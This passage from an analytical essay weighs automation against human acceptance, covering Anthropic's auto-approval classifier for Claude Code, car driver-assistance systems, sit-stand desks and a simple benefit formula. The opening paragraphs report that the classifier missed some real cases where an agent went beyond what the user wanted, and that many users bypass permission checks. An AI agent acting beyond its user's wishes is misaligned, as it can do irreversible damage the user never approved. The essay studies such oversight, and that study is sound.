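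The classifier also looks weaker against more realistic dangers. In the earlier post, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those cases were included only because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch such actions in their own work. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, the automatic mode is "arguably a regression".

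#### Misuse, or supervision in a better place

Many users had already turned off some or all of the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Like some drivers, these users accepted the automation but rejected its safeguard.

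Experienced users give agents full automatic approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt them more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security commentary on Anthropic's data, reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40% by around 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users (a turn is one round of instruction and work).

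Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, the new strategy may be better supervision than approving prompts without reading them, which provides almost no protection. Someone who watches the agent's general direction might notice that it has misunderstood the task. The high rejection rate for plans supports this, since it suggests that people still use their judgement when the question is worth their attention.

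But some of the rise in interruptions could be mechanical, because users who approve each command can stop the agent by refusing one, while users who have switched to automatic approval can only interrupt. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions come in time. An agent that is writing the wrong function wastes a few minutes before someone stops it, but a deletion can finish in a fraction of a second, before anyone can interrupt. Automatic approval is misuse in the standard sense when the agent can do irreversible damage and nothing else would prevent it. The same setting may be sensible in a sealed test environment, where the worst outcome is an afternoon of lost work.

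The trend is evidence against a fixed limit of acceptance. Automatic approval moves the agent from level 5 to something like level 7, where it acts first and the person can see what it did. Acceptance among Bekier's controllers seems to have collapsed at that step, yet experienced users take it in twice as large a share of their sessions as new users do. The trend is also the opposite of the result in Bekier and Molesworth's experiment, where a single exercise with automation lowered the tipping point.

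The two results can be reconciled because Bekier and Molesworth's participants had no choice about using the automation, whereas people who dislike Claude Code can stop using it. Those who reach 750 sessions liked it enough to stay, and they may have been more willing to grant it autonomy from the beginning. A study would have to follow the same users from their first session to find out whether individual limits change. There is also no general move to the top of the scale, since even after 750 sessions, more than half of sessions did not use full automatic approval.

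Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise. This will make later usage data harder to interpret, because a rise in unattended work may reflect the default more than users' willingness to let the tool work unattended.

### Telling resentment from too much trust

One driver may look at her phone because she finds the car's reminders insulting, and another because he thinks the car can handle everything. They behave the same way but need opposite treatment. The resentful driver needs a safeguard she can accept, which may mean fewer or gentler reminders. Fewer reminders would confirm the trusting driver's belief that he need not watch the road. He needs firmer monitoring and a better understanding of what the car can't do, but these would give the resentful driver more to evade.

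After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended better detection of distraction and stronger federal standards, which fits its diagnosis of over-reliance. To make alerts less annoying, IIHS suggests starting with an unobtrusive signal, such as a vibration, and adding sound only if the driver remains inattentive. Its research on lane-departure warnings indicates that drivers find vibrations less annoying than sounds.

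Some changes should help with both resentful and trusting drivers. The Tesla drivers received about half their warnings with a hand on the wheel. A monitor that could detect whether drivers were paying attention would spare resentful drivers many pointless reminders and still warn trusting drivers when their attention lapsed. Cars could also let drivers make small steering corrections without switching off the automation, which gives them some control and keeps them involved. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars allow this were 40 to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. That is a stated intention, though, and people who buy such cars may differ from other drivers.

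Anthropic's classifier mainly reduces annoyance by removing most of the prompts, and a person who sees only a few may read them more carefully. It could also encourage the other kind of misuse, if users conclude that anything the classifier allows must be safe. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible advice for someone who will read each command, but the experiment gives little reason to expect the average user to do so.

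A variation on the same experiment could help identify the cause. Researchers could show one group of testers a prompt for every command and another group prompts only for the few that carry some risk, then plant the same dangerous commands in both. If the second group caught most of them, the number of prompts was the problem. If the second group still approved nearly everything, fewer prompts would not be enough, and the researchers would have to find out whether the testers trusted the agent too much or could not recognise a dangerous command.

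## How much of the safety benefit is lost

A tool can lose part of its intended benefit because people switch it off, because they ignore it while it is on, or because they misuse it. A simple formula combines these losses:

realised benefit = B × u × c − m

B is the share of accidents the tool would prevent if everyone used it properly, and u is the share of the time it is on. The user goes along with a share c of its warnings or actions, and m is the harm from misuse, as a share of the same accidents.

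In an invented example, one conflict aid would prevent 30% of accidents if controllers always used it. They use it 90% of the time, so it prevents 27%. A more automated aid would prevent 60%, but controllers use it only 40% of the time, so it prevents 24%. They would have to use the second aid more than 45% of the time (27 divided by 60) for it to prevent more accidents than the first. These figures assume that controllers accept everything the aid does and never misuse it. If misuse of the second aid caused accidents equal to 5% of the original total, controllers would have to use it more than 53% of the time for its net benefit to exceed that of the first.

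Leaving c and m aside, moving up a level increases the safety benefit only if B grows by a larger factor than u shrinks, so the result depends on how steeply acceptance falls. In the earlier example of people with similar personal limits, acceptance fell from 84% at level 6 to 16% at level 7. If use fell in the same way, the level 7 tool would have to prevent more than five times as many accidents to provide the same benefit, which is impossible if the level 6 tool already prevents a fifth of them. Where personal limits varied widely, acceptance fell only from 58% to 42%, and preventing about 40% more accidents would be enough.

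The formula is easy to misapply because the benefit depends on whether the tool is on at dangerous moments, which an average over all hours can hide. Suppose a tool would prevent 30% of crashes if every driver used it, but half of drivers switch it off, and these drivers are careless and have two-thirds of the crashes. The tool then prevents 10% of crashes, not the 15% that average use would suggest. If drivers switch it off only where it is useless, they lose almost no benefit. Similarly, c should cover only the warnings that deserve a response, since a doctor who overrides a pointless drug alert loses no benefit.

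### Lane-departure warning and lane keeping

Cars provide some of the best data for this calculation. A lane-departure warning is information automation that alerts drivers who drift out of their lane without signalling. Lane keeping assistance also steers or brakes the car back into the lane. It does this without needing the driver's approval, though the driver can still steer against it, which puts it near level 7 on the ten-level scale.

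*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports the settings of 2,384 cars brought in for service at dealerships around Washington, DC. The systems kept their last setting when the car was restarted, so each setting was either a choice or an unchanged default. Some form of lane system was on in 87% of the cars, compared with 51% in a similar study in 2016. Of the cars that could steer themselves back into their lane, which was almost all of them, 76% had that function on and another 11% had only the warning on.

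The increase from 51% overstates the change, because Mazdas and Volvos made up about two-thirds of the new sample and their owners nearly always leave the system on. But Cox and colleagues also found increased use among Ford, Honda and Volvo drivers when they compared each make with its own earlier results. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the increase to less annoying alerts and controls that are harder to reach. Systems that drivers had to switch off through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button.

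Here, unlike in the invented example, systems with more automation were used more. Cars that could steer themselves back into the lane were 54% more likely to have their lane system on than cars that could only warn the driver. That figure is uncertain because only 22 cars were warning-only, but the 2016 study had many more of them and found a 35% difference in the same direction. Drivers may well prefer a small steering correction to a loud warning that they need to steer back themselves.

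#### What the crash figures already include

The largest set of crash data comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety agency, NHTSA. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It compares cars with and without a lane system by the ratio of how often they ran off the road to how often another car hit them from behind. Being hit from behind serves as a measure of exposure because it depends on how much a car is on the road but has little to do with lane keeping. For example, if equipped cars had 95 road departures for every 1,000 such collisions and unequipped cars had 100, the reduction would be 5%.

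Cars with only lane-departure warning had 2% fewer road-departure crashes, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cars that also had lane keeping had 5.3% fewer of these crashes overall and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. When cars also had lane centring, which steers continuously, the reductions were 4.4% and 10.6%. Automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%.

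It would be a mistake to multiply the 5.3% by the share of drivers who leave lane keeping on. PARTS recorded whether a car left the factory with the system, not whether it was on at the time of the crash. A driver who switched it off in the first week still counts as equipped, and her crashes still pull the average down. The 5.3% is therefore already the realised benefit, after disuse, ignored warnings and misuse have taken their share. (Medical researchers do something similar when they count every patient who was prescribed a drug, including those who stopped taking it.)

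The table shows estimates of the benefit while the system is on, calculated by dividing the PARTS crash reductions by the share of use in the settings that Cox and colleagues recorded.

| System | Measured crash reduction | Share of cars with it on | Implied reduction if always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning only | 2% (not significant) | 59% (13 of 22 cars) | About 3%, and possibly zero |
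| Lane keeping with warning | 5.3% | 76% | About 7% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 49.1% | 93% | About 53% |

On these figures, disuse lowers the crash reduction from lane keeping by less than two percentage points. Even if only 51% of drivers had it on, as in 2016, full use would raise the reduction to about 10%, still far below that of emergency braking. Lane keeping probably prevents so few crashes mainly because it often fails to stop a car from leaving the road, not because drivers don't use it.

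The division is rough because the two sources cover different places, years and makes, and because it requires assuming that drivers who switch the system off are as likely to run off the road as those who leave it on. PARTS thinks drivers' use of the lane systems probably affects its results for them. If use rose from 51% to 87% and nothing else changed, the measured benefit should have grown by about 70%. PARTS found no significant change between older and newer model years, but an increase from, say, 4% to 7% would have been hard to detect.

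IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports 11% fewer crashes of the relevant types with lane departure warning, and estimates that the warning would have prevented nearly 85,000 crashes in 2015 if every car had had it. *Studies Find Lane Departure, Blind Spot Warning Systems Work* cites a 2010 estimate that the warning could prevent 179,000 crashes a year if it worked perfectly and drivers left it on. The first estimate is about half the second, but the gap doesn't measure how much benefit is lost when drivers turn the warning off, because the two estimates define relevant crashes differently and the gap would include crashes that the warning failed to prevent while it was on.

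Another weakness of comparing equipped with unequipped cars is that buyers choose their equipment, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Work Truck describes research by Cicchino in which Nissan Rogues with partial automation and lane departure prevention had 44% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues without any crash avoidance systems. But the apparent benefit of the partial automation was about the same on fast roads as on slow ones, where drivers were unlikely to be using it. Something else about these cars or their owners must have produced much of the difference.

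Knowing whether a system was on just before each crash would settle many of these questions. Cox and colleagues cite a study that obtained this information from the data recorders of crashed Hondas. The national figures still lack it, as PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) again covers only which systems each car had. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) suggests filling the gap with data that cars transmit while driving.

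### Desks that raise themselves

In *Shared Autonomy to Reduce Sedentary Behavior Among Sit-Stand Desk Users*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2022) combined preference with benefit. They showed 279 people in the United States and India videos of four desks that move between a sitting and a standing height. The manual desk moved when the user pressed a button. The notification desk sent a phone message every 30 minutes and moved if the user agreed. With the semi-automatic "set-and-forget" desk, the user chose each morning how often it should move, and it then moved by itself. The fully automatic desk moved every 30 minutes without user input.

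Participants ranked the fully automatic desk last, significantly below each of the others. Kim and colleagues then combined the rankings with hazard ratios from research on sitting and mortality. These ratios compare the death rates of people who sit for longer and shorter stretches without a break, so the team had to assume how long people would sit at a time with each desk.

| Desk | Assumed stretch of sitting | Basis |
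|---|---|---|
| Manual | 120 minutes | Earlier research in which users changed the height once every four hours |
| Notification | 90 minutes | A guess between the manual and semi-automatic desks |
| Semi-automatic | 55 minutes | The average interval participants said they would prefer |
| Fully automatic | 30 minutes | The desk's own schedule, strictly enforced |

The semi-automatic desk had the best projected health outcome overall and among Americans. The fully automatic desk had the best projected outcome among Indians, who objected to it less. The assumed stretches of sitting were the same in both countries, so this difference came from the rankings. The best level of automation can therefore depend on the users, even when the tool and its benefits stay the same.

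The projection assumes that how people rank the desks predicts how they will use them, which is a weak assumption. Someone who likes the manual desk best may rarely raise it. Kim and colleagues cite research in which only about a third of owners still used the standing function after the first few months, typically less than once a month. Conversely, an employee whose office installs the fully automatic desk may put up with it even after ranking it last.

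The assumptions are also inconsistent between the desks. The manual desk's 120 minutes is based on how people behave, so it already includes some disuse, and weighting it by preference may count part of that disuse twice. The fully automatic desk's 30 minutes is based on users always complying, but someone who pulls up a tall stool or unplugs the desk would sit for much longer.

Kim and colleagues standardised both the rankings and the hazard ratios before combining them, so the result ranks the desks but does not estimate how many deaths each would prevent. The hazard ratios came from middle-aged and older Americans, whereas more than four-fifths of the participants were under 40. Nobody in the study used any of the desks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions limit the projection, and planned a longer study of real use.

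### Making people use it

If disuse wastes part of a tool's benefit, a government can make disuse difficult. The European Union has done this with intelligent speed assistance, which reads the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. All newly registered vehicles have had to include it since July 2024, according to the FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026).

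The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets drivers switch the system off, but it must turn back on each time the car starts. Reactivating it during a drive must not take more steps than switching it off. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance*, part of a European safety rating scheme, defines "Default-ON" similarly and adds that a function must not switch off with a single button push. According to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*, manufacturers design lane keeping to turn back on at each start partly to keep their safety ratings.

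The likely effect on use is large. In the American cars that Cox and colleagues examined, which kept the driver's last setting, a visual speed warning was on in 70%, but an audible one was on in only 14% of the cars that had it. Suppose the other 86% of drivers dislike the sound and have to silence it at every start. If they bother on half their trips, the warning will be on for 57% of all trips, about four times as often as before. (The 14% probably exaggerates the dislike, since at least some Mazdas left the factory with the warning off.)

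The safety benefit would not necessarily quadruple too, because a driver who would have silenced the warning may ignore the beeping instead. The rule then raises u, but c falls among the drivers it was meant to reach. If none of these reluctant drivers slows down, the benefit does not change, and they may become more likely to dismiss other warnings.

A system that restrains the car depends less on the driver's cooperation than one that only gives warnings. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, argues for systems that intervene. It estimates that they could reduce road deaths by 20%, and it expects the most basic permitted version, which only beeps for a few seconds, to achieve much less. Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that widespread adoption of audible warnings would prevent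 about 5% of fatal crashes. If both figures are roughly right, intervening systems would do more good even if they were used only a little more than a quarter as much. Drivers can still override them by pressing harder on the accelerator, so their benefit also depends partly on cooperation.

#### What drivers do with the off switch

The EU regulation should eventually provide better evidence. It requires manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with speed assistance on, and the share in which drivers kept to or overrode the detected limit. These correspond roughly to u and c. From July 2024, national authorities had to send the combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years. According to ETSC (2026), the Commission has committed to evaluating the wider vehicle safety regulation in 2027.

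So far, most of the European evidence is self-reported by drivers. *‘Dangerous’, ‘annoying’ and ‘absolutely hopeless’*, by the British consumer group Which?, describes a representative survey of 1,584 drivers in which about half turned off at least one assistance feature. Which? found that 42% switched off lane-keeping assistance, and GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'* reports that nearly half of users switched off speed assistance at least some of the time. In a survey by the road safety charity Brake, reported in its *Choosing a new vehicle*, only 10.9% said they had switched speed assistance off. Differences in the wording, or in how many respondents had the system, could account for much of the gap between the two speed-assistance figures.

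A German survey of more than 500 truck drivers shows why such figures can't be used directly in the formula. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% did not use their assistance systems continuously. trans.info breaks this down into 19% who switched systems off frequently and 40% who did so only occasionally. If "frequently" meant half the time and "occasionally" a tenth, the systems would still be on for about 86% of driving. Disuse also varied by system, with 56% not regularly using lane keeping, compared with 16% for speed assistance and 8% for the turning assistant.

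#### Automatic emergency braking

American law goes further for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires all new passenger vehicles to warn of an imminent collision and brake if the driver does not. It also bans any control whose only purpose is to switch the braking off, except in police vehicles. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the government told a court in March 2026 that it was preparing to propose a two-year extension. A legal challenge to the rule is on hold.

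The ban on an off switch will probably prevent few additional crashes. Many manufacturers had already removed the switch or made the braking turn back on each time the car starts. Cox and colleagues found 293 cars in which drivers could still change the setting permanently, and the braking was on in 93% of them. Raising that to 100% would increase the crash reduction by less than four percentage points, even if every car on the road still had such a setting. Requiring manufacturers to install the system matters much more than preventing drivers from switching it off.

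Forcing drivers to keep the braking on also rules out some sensible choices. Ford lets owners of its F-150 pickup switch the braking off because they may attach equipment such as a snow plough to the front bumper. The braking was off in 14% of the F-150s in the sample, and some of those owners may have had a good reason.

Improving a tool can increase both its benefit and its use without causing resentment. In a European survey with almost 13,500 responses, FIA European Bureau (2026) found that how precise drivers thought a system was, and how secure and relaxed it made them feel, influenced their satisfaction and trust, and through these how much they used it. These are drivers' own reports, so they don't prove that better precision would increase use. But lane systems that make fewer unnecessary corrections would be worth having even if use stayed the same.

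### Holding automation back

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, reject increasing automation one level at a time. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, designers should leave the person in control until the technology can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then go straight to full automation. They object to the levels in between, where people come to rely on the automation and lose practice but must still step in when it fails. In the formula, m is too large at these levels.

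Young and Stanton acknowledge the objection that imperfect automation could still save lives. They cite modelling by Kalra and Groves in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such models may leave out the harm from people's reliance on automation, and that the same sensors could support drivers instead of replacing them. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A display could use its sensors to show drivers when they are too close and leave the braking to them.

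The crash data fit poorly with that proposal. A lane-departure warning is the kind of support that Young and Stanton recommend, but on its own it had no detectable effect on road-departure crashes. Lane keeping, which steers the car, had a small effect. Emergency braking also intervenes and roughly halves front-to-rear crashes, although PARTS did not compare it with a warning alone.

Young and Stanton could call these systems exceptions. They accept automating limited subtasks, as traction control does, especially where a task requires little conscious thought or a response beyond human ability. Emergency braking fits that description because the driver keeps driving until a collision is imminent. Their principle is more convincing for partial driving automation, because its crash benefits are less certain, as the Nissan results show, and over-reliance on it has contributed to fatal crashes.

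The demand for perfect reliability is harder to defend. A system that never needs a human to take over avoids the problem of the unprepared human, even if it is imperfect. A driverless car that crashed half as often as human drivers do would be such a system, and it would still be worth having. Young and Stanton expected full automation of driving to take several decades, but robotaxis already operate with nobody at the wheel in some cities, so the jump to full automation may come one area at a time.

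The formula can be used to estimate the harm from waiting for full automation. If an intermediate tool has a realised benefit of 5% and full automation is 20 years away, holding the tool back until then would allow as many extra accidents as now happen in a whole year (20 × 5%). Harm from misuse can't justify holding it back, because the realised benefit already accounts for that harm. Waiting would make sense only if the tool delayed full automation or made people less willing to accept it.

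Users might also be reluctant to accept a sudden jump to full automation, because those who had only ever received information would have to hand over every decision at once. Kim and colleagues found that people who had used a sit-stand desk were more willing to adopt an automatic one than those who had only read about it or seen a video, and they recommend introducing automation gradually. Experience had the opposite effect in Bekier and Molesworth's experiment. Intermediate levels could therefore prepare people for full automation or put them off it, probably depending on how well the intermediate tools work.
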